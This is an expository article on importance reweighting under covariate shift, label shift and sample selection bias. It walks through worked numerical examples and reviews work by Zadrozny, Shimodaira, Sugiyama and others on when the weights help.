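# Importance reweighting for covariate shift and label shift, and its limits under selection bias

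## Source, target and the reweighting identity

Importance reweighting is a method for training or testing a predictive model on data whose distribution differs from that of the data the model will be used on. Each training example is weighted by its probability in the setting of use divided by its probability in the training data. Weighted averages over the training data then match plain averages over the setting of use. Survey statisticians were using such weights by the early 1950s. Machine learning has used them since about 2000, mostly to correct for covariate shift.

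Such mismatches are common. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of hospitals whose patients differ in demographic mix, while the relation between symptoms and disease stays the same. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) describes a case in drug discovery, where chemists may pick compounds for screening by their molecular characteristics, so that the screened compounds differ systematically from the wider chemical space. In *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, Lemberger and Panico (2020) count the lack of agreed terms among the main obstacles for newcomers. Here, the *source* is the distribution p from which the labelled training data are drawn, and the *target* is the distribution q on which the model will be used.

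### Loss and risk

An example is a pair (x, y). The inputs x are what the model sees (statisticians call them covariates), and y is the outcome or label it has to predict. A predictor h turns x into a guess h(x). A loss function ℓ(h(x), y) puts a number on the error, for instance 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one, or the squared difference between guess and outcome. The risk of h is its average loss over a distribution. For the target,

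R(h; q) = Σ q(x, y) ℓ(h(x), y),

where the sum runs over all pairs (x, y) and becomes an integral when they are continuous. The source risk R(h; p) has p in place of q. Training usually means searching for the predictor with the smallest average loss on the training examples, and that average approximates the source risk. As Bickel points out in a thesis on learning under differing distributions, the predictor that minimises the source risk need not minimise the target risk.

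In a hypothetical population of 1,000 patients, half are younger and half are older. The disease rate is 0.2 among the younger patients and 0.6 among the older ones, so 100 younger and 300 older patients are ill and the true overall rate is 0.40. A study enrols patients based only on age, with probability 0.8 for each younger patient and 0.2 for each older one. On average, it enrols 400 younger patients, 80 of them ill, and 100 older patients, 60 of them ill. Younger patients make up 80% of this sample, and its disease rate is 140/500, or 0.28.

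Prediction error shifts along with the rate. The rule "ill if older, healthy if younger" is wrong for the 20% of younger patients who are ill and the 40% of older patients who are healthy. Its risk is 0.30 in the population but 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24 in the study. The rule looks better than it is because the study has a larger share of younger patients, for whom the rule is wrong less often.

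### The identity

The correction takes three lines. Multiply and divide each term of the target risk by p(x, y):

R(h; q) = Σ q(x, y) ℓ(h(x), y)

= Σ p(x, y) · [q(x, y) / p(x, y)] · ℓ(h(x), y)

= Σ p(x, y) · w(x, y) · ℓ(h(x), y), with w(x, y) = q(x, y) / p(x, y).

The last line is an average over the source, so the target risk equals the source average of w times the loss, where w is the importance weight. For a finite sample, one averages w times the loss over the training examples. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, prove that for a fixed predictor the expected value of this weighted average is exactly the target risk, whatever the sample size. This expected value is an average over possible training samples, so the estimate from a single sample can still be far from the target risk, especially if a few examples carry most of the weight.

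The proof needs two premises. The first is *overlap*, which means that every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. (Strictly, the division needs this of every pair (x, y), but if y given x has the same distribution on both sides, overlap in x is enough.) Suppose the study had enrolled no older patients. Younger patients would then make up the whole source and half the target, so their weight would be 0.5 and the weighted disease rate would be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The true rate is 0.40, and the missing 0.30 is the older half's contribution, which no weight on younger patients can recover. The average weight can reveal this failure. Under overlap, the source average of the weights is exactly 1, as setting the loss to 1 everywhere shows, but here it is 0.5, the share of the target that the source covers. Inputs that occur in the source but never in the target do no harm,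 since their weight is zero.

The other premise is that the weights are correct. If they are wrong, the calculation gives the risk under some third distribution. In the study, ill patients make up 28% of the sample and 40% of the population, so someone might weight the ill by 0.40/0.28 and the healthy by 0.60/0.72. The weighted disease rate is then correctly 0.40, but younger patients still make up 76% of the weighted sample, so any risk that depends on age will be wrong. Getting every weight wrong by the same factor is less serious, at least for training, because doubling every weight doubles every predictor's weighted loss and does not change which predictor is best.

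### Covariate shift and label shift

The identity holds for any two distributions p and q that overlap, so the only difficulty is finding w. The full ratio q(x, y)/p(x, y) depends on outcomes in the target, which are usually not available yet. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (2026) observes that methods for an unrestricted shift typically rely on a small labelled sample from the target. Without one, we need an assumption that reduces the ratio to something we can estimate from other data, and two such assumptions are the most common.

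*Covariate shift* means that the distribution of x changes and the distribution of y given x does not. Factor both joint distributions accordingly:

q(x, y) / p(x, y) = q(x) q(y|x) / (p(x) p(y|x)) = q(x) / p(x).

The outcomes cancel, so the weight is the density ratio q(x)/p(x), which depends only on x and can be estimated without labels from the target. This applies to the study because its disease rates within each age group, 0.2 and 0.6, match the population's, and only the mix of ages differs. The density ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a younger patient and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for an older one. After weighting, the 80 ill younger patients count as 50 and the 60 ill older patients as 150, so the estimated disease rate is 200/500 = 0.40, which is the population's rate. The same weights correct the estimated risk of the age rule from 0.24 to its true value of 0.30.

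In *label shift*, the distribution of y changes but the distribution of x given y does not. Factoring the joint distribution into the distribution of y and that of x given y leaves w = q(y)/p(y), which depends only on the label. Label shift is also called prior shift, prior probability shift or target shift. Except in special cases, covariate shift and label shift cannot both hold. In the population, 25% of the ill are younger patients, but in the study 80 of the 140 ill are, which is 57%. The distribution of x given y has therefore changed, so the study is not a case of label shift, and the weights based on disease status went wrong for the same reason.

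Whether covariate shift or label shift is the more plausible assumption often depends on what causes what. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009), Amos Storkey gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes the distribution of habits but gives no reason to expect a different risk for a person whose habits stay the same, so covariate shift is a sensible model. His example of label shift is a spam filter, where the share of spam in an inbox can change while the typical wording of spam stays the same. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) goes further, arguing that label shift is incoherent for weather forecasting because today's atmosphere produces tomorrow's rain and not the reverse.

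### Selection into the training data

So far p and q have been two given distributions. Often there is really one population and a process that lets some of its members into the training data. Bianca Zadrozny, then at IBM, described this process with a *selection variable* s, equal to 1 if a member of the population enters the training data and 0 if not. The target q is the distribution of the whole population, and the source p is the distribution of the members with s = 1. Bayes' rule connects them:

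p(x, y) = P(s=1|x, y) q(x, y) / P(s=1).

Rearranging this gives the importance weight w = P(s=1) / P(s=1|x, y), as Cortes and colleagues write it. Examples that are less likely to be selected get larger weights. In *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, Zadrozny (2004) distinguishes four cases by what the probability of selection depends on.

| The chance of selection depends on | What source and target have in common | Importance weight |
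|---|---|---|
| neither x nor y | the whole distribution | 1 |
| x only | y given x (covariate shift) | P(s=1) / P(s=1 given x) |
| y only | x given y (label shift) | P(s=1) / P(s=1 given y) |
| both x and y | in general, neither conditional distribution | P(s=1) / P(s=1 given x and y) |

Selection "depends on x only" when, once x is known, y makes no further difference to the chance of selection. The ill and the healthy can still be selected at different overall rates. The study enrols 140 of the 400 ill patients (35%) and 360 of the 600 healthy ones (60%) because illness is related to age and selection is based on age alone. Among patients of the same age, the ill and the healthy have the same chance of selection, so P(y|x, s=1) = P(y|x), which is covariate shift.

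The most familiar example of selection on y alone is class balancing, which discards part of a common class so that a rare one makes up more of the data. Suppose we keep all 400 ill patients in the population and a random 400 of the 600 healthy ones. The age distribution within each class stays the same, so this is label shift, with weights 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the ill and 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for the healthy. But the disease rate rises from 0.20 to 0.27 among younger patients and from 0.60 to 0.69 among older patients. A model trained on the balanced data without weights will therefore overstate the risk for both groups.

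Statisticians who study missing data call selection that depends on neither x nor y *missing completely at random*. They call selection that depends only on x *missing at random*, which is confusing because such selection may be far from random. If y affects selection even when x is known, the data are *missing not at random*. Zadrozny applies this last term to selection on both x and y. Selection on y alone also fits the definition, but it leaves the distribution of x given y unchanged, which an analyst can use. For selection on both, Zadrozny concludes that an analyst cannot learn the relation between x and y from the selected sample unless further variables that control the selection are recorded for everyone, including the people left out.

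Zadrozny's own result concerns selection on covariates. The *bias correction theorem* states that if P(s=1|x, y) = P(s=1|x), and if this probability is above zero for every x, then for any predictor and any loss function the average loss over the population equals the average over the selected examples of

[P(s=1) / P(s=1|x)] · ℓ(h(x), y).

The proof uses the reweighting identity with the weight from Bayes' rule, which does not depend on y under the assumption. In the study P(s=1) is 0.5, so the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. By Bayes' rule, these equal the density ratios. The numerators and denominators also match, but only by coincidence, because the numbers are round. The theorem differs slightly from general covariate shift in its overlap condition. Selection from a population cannot produce an input that the population lacks, so under the theorem source and target contain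 exactly the same inputs, whereas covariate shift in general allows the source to contain extra ones. Bickel calls covariate shift the more general setting for this reason.

The theorem is practical because one can estimate the selection probabilities without outcome data. This requires a list of the population, or a random sample of it, that shows x and s for each member. Any classifier that outputs probabilities can then learn to predict s from x. If x takes only a few values, counting is enough. Cortes and colleagues divide each value's count among the selected by its count in the full list, which gives 400/500 and 100/500 in the study. When selection also depends on y, neither method can estimate the selection probabilities, because the list lacks the outcomes of the people who were not selected.

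Zadrozny argues that the weights matter even more for testing a model than for training it. Given enough data, some learning methods produce the same model whether or not the sample is biased in x. But the average error on a biased test sample can still be wrong, however large the sample, because it is an average over x, and selection has changed the distribution of x.

### How believable is selection on covariates?

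An experimenter can make the assumption true by construction. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on a model for tabular data, creates artificial shifts by picking a random point in the feature space and favouring the rows near it. The labels don't affect the choice, so the distribution of y given x stays the same. Real selection doesn't guarantee this. Zadrozny advises including in x every variable that affects selection, whether or not it helps to predict y. In a medical study, that means everything the doctors used to decide who gets the treatment.

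This is a strong requirement, and it is easy to believe it is met when it is not. Selecting patients before any outcome exists does not guarantee it, although Bickel concludes from a clinical study of this kind that the shift can only be in the inputs. If doctors leave out patients who look frail, and frailty predicts the outcome but is not in the records, then selection depends on y even given the recorded x. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) makes a similar point about drug discovery, where exclusions can rest on expert judgement or on findings about a compound's mechanism that never reached the data.

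*Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (Huang, Smola and colleagues, 2006) has the same problem in its first example, a model for diagnosing breast cancer. Most women who attend screening are middle-aged and have probably been screened within the past three years, which makes them a low-risk group. The sample therefore differs from the target population in age and, according to the paper, is also biased in y given x. Recording the date of the last screening would move at least part of that second difference into x, where weights can correct for it. The method still assumes covariate shift, though the experiments also include cases where that assumption fails.

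Zadrozny acknowledges that selection may depend on unrecorded variables or directly on y, but argues that assuming it depends only on covariates is still more realistic than the usual assumption of no bias. This comparison seems right, but it does not show how close the corrected figure is to the truth.

These papers use the term "sample selection bias" differently. Zadrozny uses it for selection on covariates, while Storkey reserves it for selection that depends on y and treats the rest as plain covariate shift. Perhaps for that reason, Storkey's chapter mistakenly reports that Zadrozny studies selection on y alone.

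### Where the weights come from

The oldest of these weights come from survey sampling. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, considered surveys that sample units with different probabilities. They estimate a population total by dividing each sampled value by its unit's inclusion probability, the probability that the survey includes that unit, and adding the results. In the patient study, the estimated number of ill people is 80/0.8 + 60/0.2 = 400, which is correct. The weighting works because a unit with inclusion probability π appears in a fraction π of all possible samples, and counting it 1/π times when it appears makes up for the samples that omit it.

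A similar method, called importance sampling, appeared in computer simulation at about the same time. In *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, Kimura and Hino (2024) trace it to a 1951 paper. To average a quantity over a distribution that is hard to sample from, one samples from an easier distribution and weights each value by the ratio of the first distribution to the second. In both surveys and simulations, the person doing the calculation has usually chosen the sampling probabilities, or at least knows them, and can compute the correct weights from them. A hospital's old records don't include these probabilities, so anyone who trains a model on them has to estimate the weights.

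Economists often study people who chose to answer a survey or take a job, so they could not rely on known selection probabilities either. Heckman (1979), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, treated the resulting bias as omitted-variable bias in a regression and corrected it in two stages. Two decades later, Shimodaira (2000) introduced the term "covariate shift" in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. He used the density ratio to fit statistical models and examined when a model does better without it.

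## Shimodaira's weighted likelihood and how much to weight

Whether a model does better with the weights depends mainly on whether it can represent the true relation between x and y. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* deals with models that assign a probability f(y|x, θ) to each outcome y at each input x. Here θ stands for the adjustable parameters, such as the slope and intercept of a line. Maximum likelihood picks the θ under which the observed outcomes are most probable, which means maximising the sum of log f(yᵢ|xᵢ, θ) over the training examples. Shimodaira's weighted version maximises

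Σ w(xᵢ) log f(yᵢ|xᵢ, θ), with w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

This is the reweighting identity with −log f as the loss.

Suppose first that the model is correct, so that some θ* gives the true distribution of y at every x. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, argues that the weights are then unnecessary. At any single x, the expected value of log f(y|x, θ) is highest at θ*, because the shortfall of any other θ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative. If θ* is best at each x, it is also best on average over any distribution of x. The weighted and unweighted fits therefore both converge to θ*, provided the inputs vary enough to identify it. The weighted fit is less efficient because it nearly discards some examples that are informative about θ*. Shimodaira shows that with a correct model and a large sample, uniform weights are the best choice.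 For linear regression with the same noise variance everywhere, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, prove that even in finite samples, neither the weighted fit nor any average of the two fits has a lower expected error on the target than the unweighted fit alone.

With a misspecified model, no θ is best at every x, and improving the fit in one region reduces accuracy in another. Ordinary maximum likelihood favours the regions where the source has most of its examples, so it converges to the best fit for the source. Weighting by the density ratio q/p makes it converge to the best fit for the target instead, while weights that are not proportional to q/p generally lead to a different θ. Given enough data, the density ratio is therefore the best weight.

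### A straight line fitted to a curve

Shimodaira's example has a single input, x, which is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 in the source, and mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3 in the target. In both, y = −x + x³ plus normal noise of standard deviation 0.3. The model is a straight line, so it is misspecified. Fitting it by maximum likelihood amounts to least squares.

As the sample grows, the least-squares slope approaches the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x, and the line passes through the point of means. If x is normal with mean m and variance v, the mean of x³ is m³ + 3mv and its covariance with x is 3v(m² + v). This gives

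slope = −1 + 3(m² + v),

intercept = (−m + m³ + 3mv) − m · slope = −2m³.

For the source, m = 0.5 and v = 0.25, so the best line is −0.25 + 0.5x. For the target, m = 0 and v = 0.09, so the best line is −0.73x. The slopes have opposite signs because the curve falls between x = −0.58 and x = 0.58 and rises outside that range. Nearly all the target inputs lie where the curve falls, while about 44% of the source inputs lie above 0.58, where it climbs steeply.

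To compare the two lines on the target, take the gap between the curve and each line and average its square. Under the target distribution the means of x², x⁴ and x⁶ are 0.09, 0.0243 and 0.0109, and the odd powers average to zero. For the target line the gap is x³ − 0.27x, so the squared error is

0.0109 − 0.54 × 0.0243 + 0.0729 × 0.09 ≈ 0.004.

For the source line the gap is x³ − 1.5x + 0.25, which gives

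0.0109 − 3 × 0.0243 + 2.25 × 0.09 + 0.0625 ≈ 0.203.

The noise adds 0.09 to both. On the source the order reverses, with 0.375 for the source line and 0.886 for the target line. The weighted fit describes the curve better where the target inputs are, but not as a whole.

The density ratio here is a bell curve that peaks at 3.6 near x = −0.28 and falls to 0.01 by x = 1, so the weighted fit gives almost no weight to the right-hand end of the data. In a simulation with 100 source examples, the weighted line was very close to an ordinary least-squares line fitted to 100 examples from the target. However, the weighting reduces the effective sample size from 100 to about 42. Huang and colleagues later reused the example to test kernel mean matching, which estimates the weights from the inputs alone.

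### Weights between none and full

The density ratio w is the best weight in the limit of infinite data. With a moderate sample, a weaker correction can give a smaller total error, because full weights remove the bias towards the source distribution but increase the variance. Shimodaira therefore weights each example by w^λ, with λ between 0 and 1. Every example counts equally at λ = 0, and λ = 1 gives the full weights. At λ = 0.5, an example whose density ratio is nine times another's gets three times the weight.

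Fitting to the source with weight w^λ amounts to fitting to a distribution proportional to p^(1−λ) q^λ. In the polynomial example, that distribution is also normal and lies between the source and the target, so the formulas for slope and intercept give the large-sample line for every λ.

| λ | Best line | Squared error on the target, without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 + 0.50x | 0.203 |
| 0.25 | −0.03 − 0.28x | 0.024 |
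| 0.5 | −0.00 − 0.55x | 0.007 |
| 0.75 | −0.00 − 0.67x | 0.005 |
| 1 | −0.73x | 0.004 |

A λ of 0.25 already removes about 90% of the avoidable error, and raising λ beyond 0.5 gains little more. The choice of λ will matter more in some other problems, and an analyst who doesn't know the true curve cannot compute such a table.

Shimodaira's way of choosing λ is an information criterion, a score computed from the training data that estimates how well a fitted model will predict new data. Write θ̂_λ for the parameters fitted with weight w^λ. The criterion is

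IC(λ) = −2 Σ w(xᵢ) log f(yᵢ|xᵢ, θ̂_λ) + 2 tr(K H⁻¹).

The first term measures how well the fitted model explains the training data. It uses the full weight w, whatever λ was used in fitting, because the aim is to predict well on the target. This term is too optimistic because θ̂_λ was fitted to the same examples, and the second term corrects for that. K is the source average of w^(1+λ) g gᵀ, where g is the gradient of log f with respect to θ. H is the source average of w^λ times the matrix of second derivatives of −log f, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In practice, sample estimates replace these averages. The criterion divided by 2n, where n is the number of training examples, estimates the expected loss on the target with a bias that shrinks faster than 1/n. If there is no shift and the model is correct, K equals H, the penalty becomes twice the number of parameters, and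 the formula reduces to Akaike's information criterion.

One then computes IC for a range of λ and keeps the λ with the lowest IC. In the polynomial example, a larger λ lowers the first term and raises the second, and for one simulated sample of 100 the minimum was at λ = 0.56. Later simulations fitted a quadratic model to data from a curve with a cubic term of adjustable size. The chosen λ was near 0 when the model was almost right and moved towards 1 as the misfit grew. When the misfit was large, full weights (λ = 1) did slightly better than the chosen λ.

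Most later work cites the 2000 paper for the weighting, but Shimodaira wrote in 2009 that the weighting was not a main contribution. He said the paper's focus was the information criterion, along with extending the argument to Bayesian inference. This is consistent with the history, because survey statisticians already fitted models with such weights under the name of pseudo-maximum likelihood. It is also consistent with *LSIC*, a set of short programs whose first version dates from December 1997, which do least squares under covariate shift and use the criterion to choose the weight.

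The criterion requires working out K and H for each model, and its derivation assumes a smooth likelihood with a well-behaved maximum. Iba and Yano (2021), in *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Weighted Inference*, offer a Bayesian alternative that avoids both requirements. A Bayesian fit yields a distribution of plausible parameters, and their penalty is the sum, over the training examples, of w^(1+λ) times the variance of the log-likelihood across that distribution. It can be computed from a single simulation run. In a test with 50 training examples and a straight-line model, their score closely followed the error on the target as λ changed, while the standard unweighted criterion did not. The test assumed that the density ratio was known.

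### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Information criteria of this kind score a model by its likelihood, so they don't apply to a classifier judged by its error rate. The usual tool there is cross-validation, which splits the training data into parts, trains on all but one, measures the loss on the part left out, and averages over the parts. Under covariate shift this estimates the source risk, so it tends to pick the λ that predicts best on the source. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply each held-out loss by w(x) before averaging.

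Their proof is short. Leave out example j and train on the other n − 1. The resulting predictor, h₋ⱼ, does not depend on example j, so the reweighting identity applies to it as it would to any fixed predictor:

E[w(xⱼ) ℓ(h₋ⱼ(xⱼ), yⱼ)] = E[R(h₋ⱼ; q)].

Averaged over j, the expected score is exactly the target risk of a predictor trained on n − 1 examples, which is almost the quantity we want. The argument holds for any loss, model or training method. The method also works under label shift, with q(y)/p(y) as the weight.

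In a regression test, Sugiyama and colleagues fitted a straight line to 150 noisy points from a wave-shaped curve. The source inputs centred on 1 and the target inputs on 2, so the line had to extrapolate into a region with few training examples. They chose λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. Choosing the λ with the lowest actual test error gave an average error of 0.069, compared with 0.077 for importance-weighted cross-validation and 0.356 for ordinary cross-validation. Noise alone accounts for 0.0625 of each figure, so the relative gap between the methods is larger than these totals suggest. In a classification test with 500 examples, the corresponding error rates were 9.0%, 10.8% and 13.2%. Estimating the densities from data instead of using the true ones increased the errors only slightly in both tests.

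Results on real data were more modest. A brain-computer interface turns electrical signals from the scalp into commands, and these signals drift between the session that supplies the training data and later use. The 14 data sets came from five people, and each posed a two-way classification task. The researchers estimated the target distribution from unlabelled signals in the first half of the later session and tested on the second half. With λ chosen by weighted cross-validation, the classifier beat the unweighted one on five data sets, lost on one and tied on eight. Compared with choosing λ by ordinary cross-validation, it did better on three data sets and never did worse. The average error rate was 19.6% without weights, 19.1% with λ from ordinary cross-validation, 18.9% with λ from weighted cross-validation and 18.2% with the best λ in hindsight.

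The three largest improvements over the unweighted classifier all came from one person's data, where ordinary cross-validation did exactly as well as the weighted version. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from being able to adjust λ rather than from weighting the validation. Some of the test sets also had only 30 or 35 examples. Sugiyama and colleagues caution that an almost unbiased score can still lead to a poor choice because it has variance, and that their proof assumes the weights are known. The variance matters most when a few held-out examples have very large weights, since these can determine which λ is chosen.

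### Averaging over several values of λ

A single sample may not contain enough information to identify the best λ, so in August 2026 Zhang and colleagues proposed averaging the candidates. They fit a linear regression for each λ on a grid from 0 to 1, then combine the fits in non-negative proportions that add up to 1. They choose the proportions to minimise the sum of two terms. The first is the mean squared difference, over the target inputs, between the predictions of the average and those of the fully weighted fit, which stands in for the unknown best line because its bias is small in large samples. Minimising this term alone would always select the fully weighted fit, so the second term penalises the average according to how much of that fit's random error it shares. The penalty is scaled by an adjustable factor, set to either 2 or the logarithm of the sample size.

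When the model is misspecified, the excess error of this average approaches that of the best possible mixture as the samples grow. The proof requires a bounded density ratio and sufficiently accurate estimates of it. If the model is correct and the penalty factor grows with the sample, the proportions concentrate on values of λ near 0, so the method can move towards the unweighted fit even if the user doesn't know that the model is correct.

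The simulations with a misspecified model used six inputs and fitted a linear model that left out two cubic terms and an interaction. Training sets had 50 to 200 examples, and each setting was repeated 1,000 times. With few examples and noisy outcomes, the unweighted fit was hard to improve on. As the noise fell, the bias of that fit mattered more and stronger weighting did relatively better. The average with the logarithmic penalty stayed competitive throughout.

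The real data came from US birth certificates. The task was to predict birth weight from about twenty characteristics of the mother, pregnancy and infant, training on births from 2016 and testing on births from 2024. In each of 1,000 repetitions, the researchers recorded how much each method's mean squared error exceeded the lowest in that repetition. The table gives the average gap in hundredths of a squared kilogram.

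| Method | 50 training examples | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over λ, logarithmic penalty | 1.031 | 0.217 | 0.077 | 0.051 |
| λ from importance-weighted cross-validation | 1.100 | 0.234 | 0.105 | 0.070 |
| λ from Shimodaira's criterion | 1.271 | 0.277 | 0.120 | 0.072 |
| No weights | 1.117 | 0.261 | 0.113 | 0.088 |
| Full weights | 1.423 | 0.349 | 0.183 | 0.099 |

Full weights did worst at every sample size, even though the aim was to predict for a population eight years later. Shimodaira's criterion beat the unweighted fit only with 200 examples, while importance-weighted cross-validation beat it at all four sizes. The criterion may have done poorly because it relies on a large-sample approximation with known densities, whereas here the samples were small and the density ratio was estimated. Averaging did best throughout, but the differences were small, at most 0.004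 squared kilograms between any two methods in the table.

There was more to correct in the polynomial example than in the birth data. The unweighted line in the polynomial example slopes the wrong way for the target, and almost any weighting helps. In the birth data, the unweighted fit was already close to the best available, so full weighting added more error through variance than it removed by reducing bias. A straight line is also an unusually rigid model for a curve, and researchers still dispute whether a more flexible model would make the weights unnecessary.

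## Whether flexible models need weights

The argument against weights is that covariate shift leaves the distribution of y given x unchanged, so a sufficiently rich model with enough data learns it at every x that occurs in the source. Under overlap, this includes every x in the target. There is then no bias for the weights to correct, but they can still add variance.

In the patient study, a model that estimates a separate disease rate for each age group gets 80/400 = 0.2 and 60/100 = 0.6 without weights, which are the true rates. With weights it gets 50/250 = 0.2 and 150/250 = 0.6, because all patients in an age group have the same weight and it cancels. A model that must give everyone the same rate estimates 0.28 without weights and 0.40 with them, because its estimate is an average of the two groups' rates and the weights change how much each group counts.

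### Storkey's argument and the replies

In the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Amos Storkey argues that papers reporting a benefit from weighting are comparing two different models. A weighted straight line that fits a curve well near the target inputs fits much of the training data badly, so it is only a local model. Several local lines that together cover all the training data would also predict well on the target without weights, but the computation spent on lines outside the target region would be wasted. Storkey therefore sees the benefit of weighting as computational, because it lets a simpler model predict well on the target.

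Storkey gives the Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that assigns probabilities to whole functions, as an example of a model that needs no weights. For a given prior, adding an input without its label does not change the predictions, so the distribution of x does not by itself affect them. Giving a training example less weight only makes the model less certain.

The book ends with comments that several contributors wrote without seeing one another's. Masashi Sugiyama accepts that a correct model does not need weights in training, but adds that very complex models have high variance, so an analyst has to choose one that is complex enough but not too complex. Some of the candidates will be too simple, and under covariate shift ordinary cross-validation gives biased estimates of their error. Sugiyama concludes that the weights are indispensable.

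Arthur Gretton reports that with plenty of data and careful cross-validation, the weighted and unweighted fits differed little, and weighting did not always help. Weighting helped more with models simpler than cross-validation would choose. Analysts may prefer such models because they are easier to interpret, or because model selection is unreliable with few examples and many inputs. Gretton gives this as the reason linear classifiers are popular in brain imaging.

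In his comment, Shai Ben-David questions the premise that a rich model learns the relation everywhere. In realistic problems, the training sample rarely contains the exact inputs found in the target. Knowing that y given x is unchanged then helps only with an assumption about how y varies with x, such as smoothness. Any such assumption restricts the model class, and the restriction may be wrong.

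### Experiments on biased samples

Zadrozny calls a learner *local* if, with unlimited data, its output depends only on the distribution of y given x. A *global* learner's output also depends on the distribution of x. Zadrozny counts logistic regression as local because it models y given x directly, and demonstrates this on artificial data, where fitting the model to a biased selection of the points gives the same curve. The model is correct for this data because the labels follow a logistic curve. If the true relation is not logistic, the fit depends on the distribution of x, as Shimodaira's straight line does. Whether a learner is local can therefore depend on the problem as well as the method.

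Zadrozny also tested four learners on the Adult data, census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. People under 30 were nine times as likely as older people to enter the biased training sets, while the test set covered everyone. For each training-set size, Zadrozny compared 50 biased samples with 50 unbiased ones.

| Learner | Category | Result with biased samples as they grew |
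|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | local | the gap to unbiased samples narrowed |
| Naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent within each class | global | the error rate rose |
| Soft-margin support vector machine, which seeks a wide margin between classes but tolerates some errors | global | the error rate fell, but the gap remained |
| C4.5, a decision-tree program | global | surprisingly good |

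Zadrozny suggests that the tree did well because the bias affects its choice of splits but not the class estimates in its leaves. Incomes are unlikely to follow a logistic curve exactly, so the result for logistic regression suggests that a model that is only slightly wrong may behave almost like a correct one. The comparison did not include weighted learners, so it measures the harm from biased sampling but not how much of that harm weights would remove.

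In a chapter of the same 2009 volume, Matthias Hein shows how much the choice of model can matter. His example is a square divided into a two-by-two checkerboard, with class 1 in the upper left and lower right fields and class −1 in the other two. The source has probability 0.1 in each upper field and 0.4 in each lower one. The target has 0.7 in the upper left and 0.1 in each of the others. Hein trained two support vector machines on 200 points and averaged the results over 20 runs. The linear one, whose class boundary is a straight line, had an error rate of 28.8% on the source and 72.4% on the target. The other used a Gaussian kernel, which allows curved boundaries, and had error rates of 5.3% and 7.9%.

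The field probabilities explain the linear result. A vertical line through the centre, with class −1 on its left, classifies both lower fields correctly and both upper fields incorrectly. Its error rate is 20% on the source and 80% on the target. Swapping the predictions on the two sides reverses these figures, so a linear classifier can do far better on the target than Hein's did. The density ratio is 7 in the upper left, 1 in the upper right and 0.25 in the lower fields, so the swapped classifier would have the lower weighted error. Hein recommends weighting for such limited classifiers but did not test it here.

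Hein expects weighting to make no difference in large samples with the Gaussian kernel. The kernel's smaller loss of accuracy probably comes from a shortage of data, since on average only 20 of the 200 training points lie in the field that holds 70% of the target. Giving those 20 points more weight does not add data there.

### When unweighted maximum likelihood is optimal

Shimodaira's result for correct models compares only weighted likelihood fits with one another, and only in large samples. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extend it to finite samples and to every possible method. They consider correct models with a fixed number of parameters and show that the excess loss of the unweighted fit on the target is, up to constant and logarithmic factors, at most

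tr(I_q I_p⁻¹) / n.

I_p and I_q are the Fisher information matrices for the source and the target, which measure how precisely an average example from each determines the parameters. The bound is small if the source is informative about the parameters that matter for the target. Ge and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for all methods, so the unweighted fit is *minimax optimal*, meaning that no method has a lower worst-case error, up to those factors. This result does not require a bounded density ratio.

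Linear regression shows how much weighting can increase the error. Suppose ten inputs are independent and standard normal in the source, and the target differs only in its mean, which has moved by a distance of 2. The trace is 10 without a shift and 10 + 2² = 14 with it, so the unweighted fit needs about 1.4 times as many examples to reach the same accuracy. For the weighted fit, the large-sample formula replaces the trace with about 677. Weighting would multiply the excess error by almost 50 for no benefit.

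The theorem also requires a smooth loss and a training loss with a single minimum, though the researchers relax the second requirement in one example. The sample must exceed a threshold, which for linear regression with a large shift grows as the cube of the number of inputs. The data must also determine all the parameters, so the theorem does not cover models with more parameters than the data can determine. But Ge and colleagues point to the many parameters of modern models when they argue that correct models are increasingly realistic.

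For misspecified models, the same paper confirms Shimodaira's finding that the unweighted fit can converge to the wrong answer, and it constructs a case in which the weighted fit is minimax optimal. Its guarantee for weighting requires a bounded density ratio.

### Kernel regression and the size of the penalty

A model with a fixed number of parameters is not very flexible. Kernel ridge regression can fit a much wider range of functions. It chooses the function f that minimises

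average of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²,

where the norm ‖f‖ is larger for rougher functions and the penalty λ controls how smooth the fit is. (This λ has nothing to do with Shimodaira's exponent.) Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, assume that the true function has a finite norm and that the density ratio never exceeds some number B. They prove that the unweighted fit is then minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, provided that λ is chosen to suit B.

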